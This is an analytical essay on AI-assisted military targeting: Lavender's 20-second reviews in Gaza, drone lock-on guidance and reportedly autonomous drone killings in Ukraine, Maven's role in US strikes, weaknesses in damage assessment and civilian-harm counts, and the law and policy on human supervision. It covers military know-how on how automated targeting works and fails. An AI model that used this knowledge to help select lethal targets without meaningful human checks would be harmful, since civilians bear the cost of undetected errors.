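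- Conditions changed after the check. Hundreds of thousands of people fled their homes and many changed phones, so signs that had once pointed to militants became common among civilians.
- The list could be right about a man and the strike still hit a house he had left.

Checking that the target is male would catch few of these mistakes, because it works only when the software has marked a woman. A civilian man would pass however carefully the officer looked. Short reviews did save a lot of time. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 reviews take about 206 hours, which five people could finish in little more than a week. At ten minutes each, they would take almost 6,200 hours, or nearly eight weeks for a team of 20. That is a lot of work, but a large military could do it, so the short reviews look more like a choice than a necessity.

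Total deaths in Gaza cannot show how often Lavender misidentified people. The officers also told +972 that early in the war the army was prepared to kill 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on one junior militant. The military says it weighs the expected harm of each strike individually. If the officers were right, many civilians died in strikes on people Lavender had identified correctly. Those deaths would reflect what commanders were willing to accept, and neither a more accurate list nor a more attentive reviewer would have prevented them.

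### How a drone finishes an attack in Ukraine

In Ukraine, the software's main task usually begins after a person has chosen the target. A pilot flies a small drone by watching its video, but jamming often cuts the radio link just as the drone nears its target. With last-stage guidance, the pilot marks an object on the screen, and software on the drone steers towards it even if the link fails. Such a drone is a semi-autonomous weapon in the Pentagon's sense, because the pilot selected the object. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), this final stage was the only one in which either side had so far used machine vision on a large scale.

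In its simplest form, the software stores the appearance of the marked patch of the image. In each new frame it looks for the best match near the last position, then steers to keep that match in the centre. It can do this without identifying the object, so if the pilot marks a tractor after mistaking it for a tank, the software will track the tractor just as it would a tank.

The lock also fixes the pilot's decision while the scene continues to change. A drone that flies at 20 metres a second and locks on from 400 metres away takes 20 seconds to hit. In that time, a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour can cover almost 280 metres, perhaps from an empty road into a market. Soldiers in a truck could climb out and surrender, or a medic could run up to it. A simple tracker would keep guiding the drone to the target in each case. It may also lose the truck behind smoke and lock onto a similar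 one when the view clears.

Engineers designed last-stage guidance to continue an attack when the link fails, but the pilot can then no longer turn the drone away. A drone without such guidance is not always safer, since it may crash wherever it loses its signal. Locking on later leaves less time for the scene to change before impact, but jamming is then more likely to stop the attack before lock-on.

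Aero Center and every other Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times said they always leave the decision to strike to an operator, according to a March 2026 article on the Air Force Times website. Ihor Matviyuk of Aero Center said this was to protect civilians. Another reason is practical, as automatic targeting misses many camouflaged targets. But companies have an interest in sounding responsible, and Matviyuk also wants drones to depend "less and less" on people. Kramer (2026) points out in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that pilots have become prime targets. The companies' restraint may not last, because a drone that needs no pilot keeps one more soldier away from the front.

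### Two reports of killings without a supervisor

Both sides have tested drones that choose their own targets. These weapons are autonomous rather than semi-autonomous, but the reports about them show how hard it is to establish what a machine did when nobody was watching.

The earlier test took place near Bakhmut, reportedly around mid-2024, and became public in June 2026. The account comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a games entrepreneur now with a drone start-up, who described the test to New Scientist. After launch, the drones switched to a mode in which they searched a set area and attacked what they found. Smith's *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* says there was no video feed or other connection to them. Castellanos-Jankiewicz's *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026) reports ten drones and a toll of at least two combatants, and treats the event as fact. Small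 Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) is more cautious, adding "if confirmed".

That caution is sensible, because Kokhanovskyy works in the industry that sells such drones and the drones sent back no pictures. Evidence of whom they hit would have to come from elsewhere, such as a reconnaissance drone overhead or soldiers who later reached the field. The test is plausible, because the technology exists and both armies have reasons to try it. But an outsider cannot tell whether the drones recognised soldiers or attacked anything warm that moved, a difference that would matter if a civilian walked into the area.

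The evidence for the other case is better. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians, including Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student. Kramer reports the findings of Ukrainian investigators and drone experts who examined wreckage from this attack and others. Operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station and pick out its own target there, probably propane tanks, but it hit a wall on the way in.

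The claim that the drone selected targets depends mainly on its code, which Ukrainian officials say lists the types of object it had learned to attack. The other findings are weaker evidence of autonomy. The drones had no antennas, and none of the group of about six was transmitting, so no pilot was steering them by radio, but a drone flying to preset coordinates needs no antenna either. Each of the two recovered drones that officials showed to reporters contained a small Nvidia computer, and Nvidia confirmed the model from photographs. The computer could be there only for navigation, since investigators also found terrain images that a drone could use to stay on course. Meduza adds that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in The New York Times's article.

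The investigators' conclusion is probably right, but "AI killed three civilians" could mislead readers about how it happened. The drone failed to clear a wall, and nothing published suggests that it misidentified Bubynets as a soldier or a propane tank. A pilot with a live picture might have steered around the wall, or might have crashed as well. People had also chosen to send an armed drone to a petrol station in a city, and a human supervisor in the Russian chain of command evidently would not have stopped them.

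Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said in an interview that Ukraine also tested a self-targeting drone in strikes on Russian-occupied Crimea but has not mass-produced it (*Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*). No deaths from those strikes have been reported.

### Are people without the software any better?

None of these cases shows that people would have done better without AI. People have a long record of hitting the wrong target, as the Afghan casualty analysis that Work cites shows. In September 2016, more than a year before Maven reached Somalia, a US strike there killed up to 22 friendly troops.

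Ray Ramos, who led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, describes a mistake of this kind in *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026). In August 2009 the platoon was 20 hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khost. Radio intercepts suggested the enemy was closing in. Snipers with powerful scopes reported movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos gave permission to fire, and the shots wounded two Rangers. Ramos thinks software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome.

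Software might have helped, but only if it had data that contradicted Ramos's sources, such as the live positions of the other Rangers on the ridge. Those sources all agreed, so a program that combined only them would have reported the same agreement. Software is better suited to making that comparison than a tired officer under fire. Ramos still opposes letting machines decide whom to attack in close combat, because they cannot judge intentions in a confused scene.

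The argument for machine assistance is strongest where the alternative is a weapon that cannot sense its surroundings. An artillery shell lands where the crew aimed it, even if people have arrived there since. A drone with a camera could at least be programmed to turn away from a crowd. For this reason, some experts cited by Kramer argue that militaries should one day be required to put AI in their weapons. Reducing harm was also one of the original aims of Maven. In an interview that techyes reposted, Manson said that many of its military operators wanted to save American lives and protect civilians.

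Critics answer that real systems fall short of this ideal. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a US research group, argues that militaries link several flawed algorithms, each building on the output of the last, and that people then accept the result "without corroborating that evidence" (AI Now Institute's *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*). Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford, told Keating that there were always bad intelligence officers who didn't question their data. Schneider thinks AI makes it easier for them to be confident and harder to see where the data came from.

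Schneider was commenting on an incident in which an analyst using AI wrongly reported that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN's sources said US forces were preparing to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air, when someone discovered the mistake. The case supports both sides to some extent, because AI contributed to a serious mistake and a later check caught it in time. It is not publicly known how the analyst used AI or what exposed the error.

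Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Suppose a force without software carries out 100 strikes and 10% hit the wrong target. With software it carries out 300, and 5% hit the wrong target. Each strike is half as likely to be a mistake, but the number of mistakes rises from 10 to 15. Supporters can correctly point to the lower error rate, and critics to the higher total. Which matters more depends on what the extra 200 strikes achieved and whether the force would otherwise have used artillery, sent in troops or done nothing.

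The best test would be to give the same evidence to staff with and without the software and compare how many wrong targets each group chose. Wartime records are a poor substitute, but they could still help if outsiders knew which strikes involved the software, which they rarely do. The number of US strikes that used Maven's algorithms in Iraq and Syria is classified. An official said Maven had helped find targets for the American strikes of February 2024, but US Central Command later said it "did not know" about the use of AI, according to The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026). In Somalia, Africa Command had announced at least 104 strikes in 2026 by the end of November, but it stopped publishing its estimates of casualties and civilian harm in 2025, as DeCamp reports in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026).

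This gap would make a benefit as hard to detect as a harm. Suppose that 1 in 7 of the 153 later strikes in Somalia would have harmed civilians without Maven, and that Maven contributed to one in five of the strikes and halved the risk in those. About 20 strikes would then have harmed civilians instead of 22. Nobody could detect that decrease, or a similar increase, in Airwars' records without knowing which strikes Maven had contributed to.

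## Whether errors are discovered after the strike

After a strike, analysts carry out a battle damage assessment to find out what the weapon hit and what effect it had. The US military divides this work into three phases. In the first, analysts use early evidence, such as video from the aircraft, to establish whether the weapon hit the chosen point and what physical damage it did. In the second, they judge whether the target can still do its job, since a radar station with a hole in its roof may still transmit. In the third, as Cohen explains, analysts go through all the relevant satellite images and other intelligence to work out what happened and how the strike affected the wider mission. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) usually carries out the third phase.

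The process mainly helps commanders decide whether to attack a target again. It is poorly suited to finding wrongly chosen targets because the analysts start from the target file, so a strike that hits the wrong target can be rated more successful than one that misses it. For example, if the file lists a truck full of water pipes as a rocket launcher, the first-phase analysts will see a destroyed truck at the right coordinates, and the second-phase analysts will correctly conclude that it can't launch rockets.

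The third phase has a better chance of exposing a wrong target because it brings in more sources. After the strike on the Minab school, the first two phases took less than a week and indicated that US forces were responsible, but by then the deaths were international news. By early July nobody had ordered the third phase. A US official told Cohen that an independent investigation had replaced it, because the inquiry had to be separate from any agency with a role in the strike. That concern is reasonable, since the DIA may have been responsible for the outdated database entry. But it is mainly a reason to keep the DIA from judging who was at fault, and a third-phase review would not have judged that.

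Cohen's sources said the review and the investigation could have run at the same time. They also said senior leaders did not want a repeat of 2025, when a DIA review contradicted President Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. The agency's director later lost his job. Whether or not that concern explains the decision on Minab, the 2025 episode gives analysts a reason to be cautious about reporting that a strike went wrong.

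### The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

On the night of 2–3 February 2024, US aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria over about half an hour to retaliate for a drone attack that had killed three American service members in Jordan. Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, died that night in Al-Qaim, an Iraqi town near the Syrian border.

There are two accounts of how Al-Rawi died. A few days afterwards, his brother Anmar told CNN that the strikes had hit three houses where a militia stored weapons, and that rockets from the burning store flew in all directions for four hours. Al-Rawi went out to check on their father, and neighbours saw a stray rocket hit a car next to him, according to Tawfeeq's *‘We hold the US responsible,’ says brother of Iraqi student killed*. The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026), a joint investigation with Airwars, reports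 that a US missile hit the car. In the first account, the Americans attacked a real weapons store and either misjudged or accepted what would happen when it burned, while in the second, a person or a program may have chosen the car as a target.

The US-led task force against Islamic State was still reviewing the case in May 2024 (CJTF-OIR, 2024). On 31 December, it accepted in its *Quarterly Civilian Harm Report* (CJTF-OIR, 2024) that US strikes near Al-Qaim and al-Mayadeen, in Syria, had "more likely than not" killed two civilians. Airwars points out that the report did not specify which country they died in. A two-line letter of condolence to the family followed in January 2025.

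That summer, the Department of Defense's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2025) listed one man killed at Al-Qaim. The unit involved had not interviewed witnesses or visited the site. Its assessment relied on airborne sensors, which had a clear view of the strike, and on intelligence, images, public reports and information from the Iraqi foreign ministry. The military was still considering a payment to the family, but Anmar says they never received one.

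The role of AI is less clear. Later in February 2024, Schuyler Moore, then US Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets of that night's strikes. When Airwars and The Independent asked about al-Rawi two years later, a spokesperson first replied that there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 that Moore had described.

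The second answer could be literally true. According to Airwars, an unnamed official said at the time that US forces had also attacked a few targets that appeared as the mission began, so the strike may not have been on the original list. But a force that keeps its target lists should be able to check. Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, told The Independent that the answer implies the military does not keep a record of how it selected its targets.

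Another possibility is that the records exist but the people who investigate civilian deaths do not see them. The military treats the number of strikes that used Maven in Iraq and Syria as classified, which suggests that someone may have counted them. Whitworth said in 2025 that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency puts a standard notice on intelligence products made with AI. That notice may not reach the strike file.

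Central Command also said that its investigation found no errors in the analysts' vetting or in the estimate of civilian harm, which would fit the account of the stray rocket. But investigators who did not know whether software had proposed the target could not have ruled out a software error. Airwars describes al-Rawi as apparently the first civilian the US military has acknowledged killing in an AI-assisted strike, although the military has not acknowledged that AI assisted the strike.

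### Why official and independent counts differ

The Pentagon counted two civilians killed by US operations worldwide in 2024, one of them a child who died on a weapons range in Syria. For 2025, its *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026) lists 153 civilians killed and 243 injured, all in three air strikes on Yemen that April. Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026) notes that another 18 incidents were still under investigation. The total therefore depends heavily on which cases officials have finished. The Pentagon's report also gives inconsistent figures for a strike in Saada that hit a migrant detention centre. Its table lists 68 people killed and 47 injured, while its text lists 47 killed and 68 injured.

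Official counts can change years later, in either direction.

| Strike | Earlier official count | Later official count |
|---|---|---|
| El Buur, Somalia, April 2018 | No civilians killed (2018), then 2 (2019) | 3 killed (2026) |
| Babylon province, Iraq, December 2023 | 1 killed, 2 injured (2024) | 2 killed, 1 injured (2025) |
| Al-Qaim, Iraq, and al-Mayadeen, Syria, February 2024 | 2 killed (2024) | 1 killed, at Al-Qaim (2025) |

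The third victim at El Buur was a teenage boy. US Africa Command recognised his death after civil society groups sent information and its staff re-examined video of the strike with new methods. The military had therefore held some of the evidence for seven years.

Airwars works from local news, social media posts and conversations with people in the area. For Minab, its researchers rebuilt family trees to match children with parents who had also died, and identified at least 157 dead (Airwars, 2026). The Pentagon usually starts with a report of harm and tries to match it to a known US operation. If staff find no match, they can recommend going no further. In 2024 Africa Command closed five reports, four of them because it could not match them to an attack. An unmatched report may be false or describe another force's attack, but it may also describe a US strike and have the date or place slightly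 wrong.

The Pentagon and independent researchers each have evidence that the other lacks. The Pentagon has planning files, classified intelligence and its own video, though aerial video may show that a man died without showing whether he was a fighter. Independent researchers can more easily find people who knew the dead. US assessors interviewed no witnesses to any of the three Yemen strikes and visited none of the sites, because the area was contested.

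The two sides may also disagree about who counts as a civilian. The Pentagon leaves out people who lost their legal protection by taking part in hostilities. Its report lists no civilian deaths from its 2025 strikes on people it calls "narco-terrorists" in the Western Hemisphere. If officials wrongly put someone in such a category, the error will not appear in the civilian casualty count. Independent monitors can also be more cautious than the military about counting someone as a civilian. The US military accepted that al-Rawi was a civilian, but Airwars included him only in its maximum estimate because one local source listed him among a militia brigade's dead.

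The official process also depends on outsiders. The task force learned through Airwars of both air strikes in its December 2024 list of confirmed cases. A death that no relative or journalist mentions online may therefore be missing from both counts. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026) criticises Britain's Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm.

The number of active investigations can be a poor guide to how many possible errors the military knows about, as the Iran war shows. Admiral Brad Cooper told senators in May that there was one active civilian casualty investigation from 13,629 munitions (The Intercept, 2026). But in March, Central Command had said it was "looking into" reports that a strike near the city of Lamerd hit a sports hall and a neighbouring school. At least 21 people died in that area on the same day as the Minab strike, according to the Washington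 Examiner's *US military ‘looking into’ possible second strike that hit civilian target* (2026). Cooper's figure may have left out preliminary reviews, or Central Command may have closed the Lamerd case or never opened one.

### Cuts to the offices that investigate

In August 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to prevent, investigate and respond to civilian harm. CIVIC (2024), a group that works to protect civilians in war, called the plan an "unprecedented commitment". Under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon has since cut much of the staff for this work, including most of those at its civilian protection centre. The centre still exists and has published a report on its work up to September 2025, as federal law requires (Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026)). According to Crosscheck, an unsigned website, critics put the cut to Central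 Command's own team at about 90%, which left one person. This figure needs confirmation because the source is unsigned.

In July 2026, Democratic lawmakers accused Hegseth of "gutting" the Pentagon's work on civilian harm. The Pentagon's casualty report, published the following month, does not mention the cuts. It describes efforts to reduce civilian harm as a response to "both strategic and moral imperatives" and cites a 2023 instruction that requires the regional commands to maintain teams that assess civilian harm.

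Staff numbers limit how many strikes can be checked. In the first month of the Iran war, 13,000 targets were reportedly struck. If a first check of each took an hour, ten people could finish in about eight months, while one person would need about six and a half years. In practice, one person would have to wait for complaints and choose among them, so strikes that nobody complained about would not be checked. The official count of civilian deaths could then fall even if the real number rose.

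The Intercept has also reported that the Pentagon brought in AI assessments as it cut these staff. Software could go through thousands of images faster than one person. But if it relied on the same database as the targeting software, it would probably make the same mistakes, another case of shared-cause failure.

### Estimating what both lists missed

Two incomplete lists can sometimes show how many incidents are on neither. Suppose a military lists 60 incidents of civilian harm, an independent group lists 40, and 20 are on both lists. Together they have recorded 80 different incidents (60 + 40 − 20). The group found 20 of the military's 60, or one-third. If it also found one-third of all incidents, its 40 must be one-third of the total, which gives 120:

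estimated total = (60 × 40) ÷ 20 = 120

About 40 incidents would then be on neither list. Biologists use the same method to estimate fish populations, by marking some fish and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. With numbers this small, the true total could be between about 90 and 150, even if chance is the only source of error.

The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, so that being on one does not make an incident more or less likely to be on the other. Suppose the military adds 15 cases it learned about from the independent group, and the group adds none of the military's. The military's list grows to 75 and the overlap to 35. The formula now gives (75 × 40) ÷ 35, or about 86, which suggests that only about six incidents are missing instead of 40, even though nobody has discovered a new one. The US task force takes cases from Airwars, so a simple comparison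 of their lists would have this problem.

The estimate is also too low when both lists miss the same kinds of incidents. If another 50 incidents happened in villages with no telephone signal, and neither list could include them, the formula would still give 120 when the true total was 170. The estimate is too high when the lists cover different places. If the military mostly recorded incidents in the countryside and the group mostly recorded those in cities, the overlap might be only 10, and the estimate would double to 240.

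Mistakes in matching incidents between lists also distort the estimate. The task force put the Al-Qaim and al-Mayadeen strikes in a single entry, while Airwars has a separate record for each. If researchers failed to match 5 of the 20 incidents that are on both lists, the estimate would rise from 120 to 160. A third list can help statisticians detect some of these problems, but it cannot reveal incidents that all three are bound to miss.

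Even a perfect estimate of incidents of harm would not show how many were targeting errors, because commanders sometimes expect civilian deaths and attack anyway. The public entries for the three Yemen strikes do not explain why civilians died, so readers cannot tell whether the military misidentified something, misjudged the blast or accepted the deaths in advance.

### Measuring the software and the supervisor

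A force must find its wrong strikes to tell how well its software and supervisors work. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 28 are wrong. Supervisors reject 12 of these and approve the other 16. The force knows about the 12 rejections, but its conclusions depend on how many of the 16 wrong strikes its investigators find.

| Wrong strikes found | Apparent error rate of the software | Apparent share of errors that supervisors miss |
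|---|---|---|
| 0 of 16 | 1.2% | 0% |
| 8 of 16 | 2.0% | 40% |
| 16 of 16 | 2.8% | 57% |

A force that never investigated its strikes would find none of the errors its supervisors missed, so it would conclude that they catch every error. If it then hired investigators, they would find more errors, and both its software and its supervisors would seem to get worse even if neither had changed.

Investigators must also be able to link each wrong strike to the software's logs. Airwars has reviewed many of the US military's internal assessments of civilian harm, including the more than 1,000 that the Pentagon released to The New York Times. It found that they cover whether civilians were harmed, but not the technology used to choose the target. The same information was missing at first for the Minab strike. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (March 2026)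 noted that nobody had confirmed whether AI played a part.

The log would have to record whether the software found the target, ranked it or only summarised a document about it. A yes-or-no entry for AI would be the same in nearly every file, because Maven supported almost all of the roughly 13,500 US strikes in Iran, according to *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus. The log would also need the software version, the age of the data, any confidence score, and what evidence the supervisor opened and for how long. Without these details, investigators could not tell whether an error came from a bad image label, an old database entry or a hurried approval, each of which needs a different fix.

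The commentary also cites advice from the International Committee of the Red Cross that militaries review operations afterwards, and re-test or suspend AI systems when doubts arise about their reliability. Undiscovered errors raise no such doubts, and they may even carry over into later versions of the software. If developers retrain a model on past strikes and the records still list the truck with the water pipes as a rocket launcher, the model will learn to repeat the mistake.

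A force could estimate its error rate by choosing 300 of 13,000 strikes at random and investigating each one thoroughly, whether or not anyone had complained. If 6 were wrong, the best estimate would be 2%, or about 260 of the 13,000, with a plausible range of roughly 100 to 560. Investigators could not visit most sites in enemy territory, but they could order new satellite images and telephone people who live nearby. To measure how well supervisors judge recommendations, they would also have to check a random sample of the ones supervisors had rejected.

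## What law and military policy require of the human supervisor

The main legal duties of someone who approves a strike come from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions. People who plan or decide on an attack must do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is military, even if nobody suspects a mistake. Their duty to cancel or suspend the attack applies only once it becomes apparent that the target isn't military, that it has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive.

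### When nothing makes the error apparent

The F-15E crew over Kosovo fulfilled the duty to cancel when they saw a steeple and steered their weapon into a field. If they had dropped a GPS-guided bomb on the same coordinates, they would have destroyed the church without breaching this duty, because no steeple would have appeared on their screen. On its own, the duty to cancel offers no protection against errors that stay hidden, and little against errors discovered too late to stop the weapon.

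The protocol also requires attackers, in cases of doubt, to presume that a building normally used for civilian purposes, such as a school, is civilian. This rule has the same weakness, because an officer whose file lists the building as a military site may have no doubt.

Most of the legal protection against undetected errors must therefore come from the duty to verify. Article 57 also requires "constant care" to spare civilians, which Just Security reads as a duty that continues through planning and execution. On that reading, a force that fires several missiles at one place should consider whether the first impact has revealed anything, if there is still time to divert the others. The treaty doesn't specify how often anyone has to check.

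What is feasible depends on the time and resources available. Just Security argues that attacking a fixed building on the basis of years-old data, when public satellite images showed its new use, is hard to reconcile with the duty to do "everything feasible". A Patriot crew with a minute to decide can check much less. Fast software makes the standard harder to apply, because an officer with 72 seconds per target could truthfully say there was no time for a longer check. But a commander chose that pace, so if the target is a building that will still be there tomorrow, the better test is whether the force could have gone more slowly. Article 57 supports this test because it covers the people who plan an attack as well as those who approve it.

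The law also leaves some room for honest mistakes. According to Just Security, a target must actually be military, but the United States accepts a reasonable, good-faith belief that it is. Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas (*The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*) that investigators of the Minab strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI involved. It is hard to judge whether relying on software was reasonable without knowing its error rate, and forces that find few of their mistaken strikes don't know that rate.

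### Which states must follow these rules

More than 170 states, including Russia and Ukraine, have joined Additional Protocol I, but the United States, Israel, Iran and Turkey have not. According to Just Security, the duty to verify is part of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Some governments are wary of that argument. In September 2026, Turkey accepted a UN text on autonomous weapons but stated for the record that its acceptance did not make the wording settled customary law, according to an automatic UN transcript.

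Article 36 of the same protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) points out that many states are legally required to conduct these reviews. The United States conducts them under its own policy.

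A weapons review can reveal that a missile's seeker cannot tell a bus from a troop carrier, but not that a database entry will go out of date years later. States also do not have to publish their reviews, and it is debatable whether target-recommendation software counts as a means or method of warfare. A state that thinks it doesn't could review the missile carefully and never review the software that recommends its targets.

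### The Pentagon's directive

DoD Directive 3000.09 sets the US rules for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The 90-day deadline for updating it passed in early September 2026, but the government had not published a new version by the end of that month, according to 凤凰网's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), a Chinese summary of Washington Post reporting. The 2023 text remains the latest publicly known version.

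The central rule of U.S. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 is that a weapon's design must let its users exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The directive does not define "appropriate". The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) explains that the United States leaves the term open on purpose, because the right level varies with the weapon, the mission and even the function within a single weapon. A system that shoots down drones over a ship may need less human input than an attack drone over a city.

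This rule governs design, so a screen that shows an officer all the evidence and waits for a click allows human judgment, even if the officer clicks after three seconds. Another clause requires people to use these weapons with appropriate care and in line with the law of war, but it sets no minimum time or amount of evidence for a check.

The directive is more specific about testing. Developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions, against enemies who adapt and use countermeasures, and test it again after software changes. If the weapon cannot complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended, it must break off or request further input from the operator. Its controls must be easy for trained operators to understand and must give clear feedback on the system's status. The crew of the Gettysburg lacked such feedback and did not know that their identification equipment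 had failed.

The directive also requires weapons to be robust enough to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures". It gives no number for an acceptable failure rate, so testers cannot use it to calculate how many trials they need. A program manager who accepts 1 wrong attack in 100 could stop after about 300 trials without an error and still claim to comply, while a limit of 1 in 1,000 would require about 3,000.

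Three senior Pentagon officials must approve some weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for urgent military need. Most weapons that a person supervises are exempt.

| System | Does the directive cover it? | Does it need senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Guided bomb or missile aimed at a target a person selected | Yes | No |
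| Drone that can finish an attack on a selected target after losing its link | Yes | No, if it cannot pick new targets by itself |
| Air-defence battery in automatic mode that protects a staffed base from missiles | Yes | No, if an operator supervises it |
| Drone that searches for vehicles and attacks them by itself | Yes | Yes |
| Separate software that recommends buildings for a person to approve | No | No |

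Semi-autonomous weapons covered by the exemption must still undergo testing and legal review, but the most senior officials look closely only at weapons with no human approval step and leave the rest to the armed services. This makes sense if a person's approval usually stops errors. But an exemption would cover the Tomahawks that hit Minab, and one would also cover the Patriot, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, when it defends a base.

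Target-recommendation software such as Maven falls outside the directive because it is not a weapon system, though software built into a weapon's fire control would probably count as part of the weapon. The Pentagon's 2020 guidelines on AI do cover target-recommendation software and also call for "appropriate levels of judgment", as Lyngaas notes, but they contain no equivalent of the directive's senior review. When CNN asked about the latest legal guidance on AI in war, a Pentagon official cited the 2023 directive anyway and said that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself".

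### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states that restricts particular kinds of weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

An expert group spent three years drafting possible elements of an agreement. Early in the group's final week, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep a paragraph on human control and judgment. The paragraph provided for a responsible chain of command, a way to switch the weapon off, assurance that only a person could change the targets, and limits on targets, time and area.

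IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which summarizes a Washington Post report, says that on the last day of the talks the United States and Russia got several safeguards removed from the text, including a requirement that people review targets selected by AI. The Post relied on documents and three unnamed people, but public statements partly support its account. A week later, Austria's delegate complained of "important paragraphs deleted" and last-minute changes by a few delegations, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said that the text still required control and human judgment, and that people must be able to understand a weapon's expected effects.

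Much of the text would not apply to semi-autonomous weapons. In den Bosch explained that it excludes weapons that can attack only a group of targets that people have identified, such as a particular formation, but covers weapons that pick their own targets from a general class. Coverage depends on what a system "is capable of doing", so the text would cover a drone that could choose its own targets even if its operator always approved them. That is stricter than the Pentagon's approach, under which a weapon's classification also depends on how people use it. The deleted rule on reviewing AI-selected targets came closest to addressing the work of a targeting supervisor.

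The treaty's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the draft. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the decision grew weaker during the final night. A clear majority had supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By about two in the morning, the proposal was to "negotiate" an "instrument" of unspecified legal force, including prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the prohibitions. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions were gone.

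The expert group now has until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument. States will decide afterwards whether it is binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Swiss ambassador who presided called this a "significant step forward". The campaign group Stop Killer Robots, which counted 98 states as supporting or open to a binding agreement, called it a diluted mandate. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) also objected, saying it "regrets" that states failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

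The governments disagree more about whether new law should define how people stay in charge than about whether they should be in charge at all. Russia told a September meeting that human control was important but that each state should decide its form. The United States rejected the words "human control" in March and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". Its delegates argue that existing law already requires judgment where it matters, and that a fixed standard would constrain American forces while their enemies ignored it. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and others answer that the existing laws of war were not written for automated targeting decisions. The Lieber Institute's article sympathizes with the American case for flexibility but warns that without minimum rules for reviews the standard may become "more formal than substantive", citing the 20-second checks reported in Gaza.

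A binding rule on human control would help most where a weapon would otherwise attack without approval. It would help less where a supervisor has full control but is given false information. A rule could help there only if it specified what evidence the supervisor must see, and the talks have produced no such requirement. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has started to raise the problem. Laurent Gisel, a senior ICRC lawyer, told Gault for *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War* (2026) that people tend to trust machines more when they are tired, stressed or hurried, which is "exactly the situation in which soldiers are in".

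### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic, whose model Claude was already part of Maven, fell out with the Pentagon over its contract. Anthropic wanted the contract to rule out using its models for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance, while the Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use". In a February statement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that today's leading AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons, but he accepted partly autonomous ones. Defense Secretary Hegseth told senators that "we follow the law and humans make decisions".

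The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued. They were still in what Lyngaas called a "messy legal battle" in the spring, and the status of the dispute in December is unclear. Meanwhile, OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon that refers to the existing policy on human control, according to the Lieber Institute. Unless the contract fixes which version of the policy applies, such a clause may offer less protection than a ban in the contract, because the Pentagon can rewrite its policy.

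Anthropic's restriction would not have prevented an error like the one at Minab, because it applied to weapons that attack without a person's decision. In the Iran war, Claude helped flag potential targets for commanders to consider. The dispute was about whether a company may set limits beyond those in law and policy. It did not settle how carefully a person must check the targets a model flags.

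### Who answers for an error nobody noticed

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human, even one who had little control over the system. Elish compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the people who built it. The paper's cases include Three Mile Island and the 2009 loss of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic.

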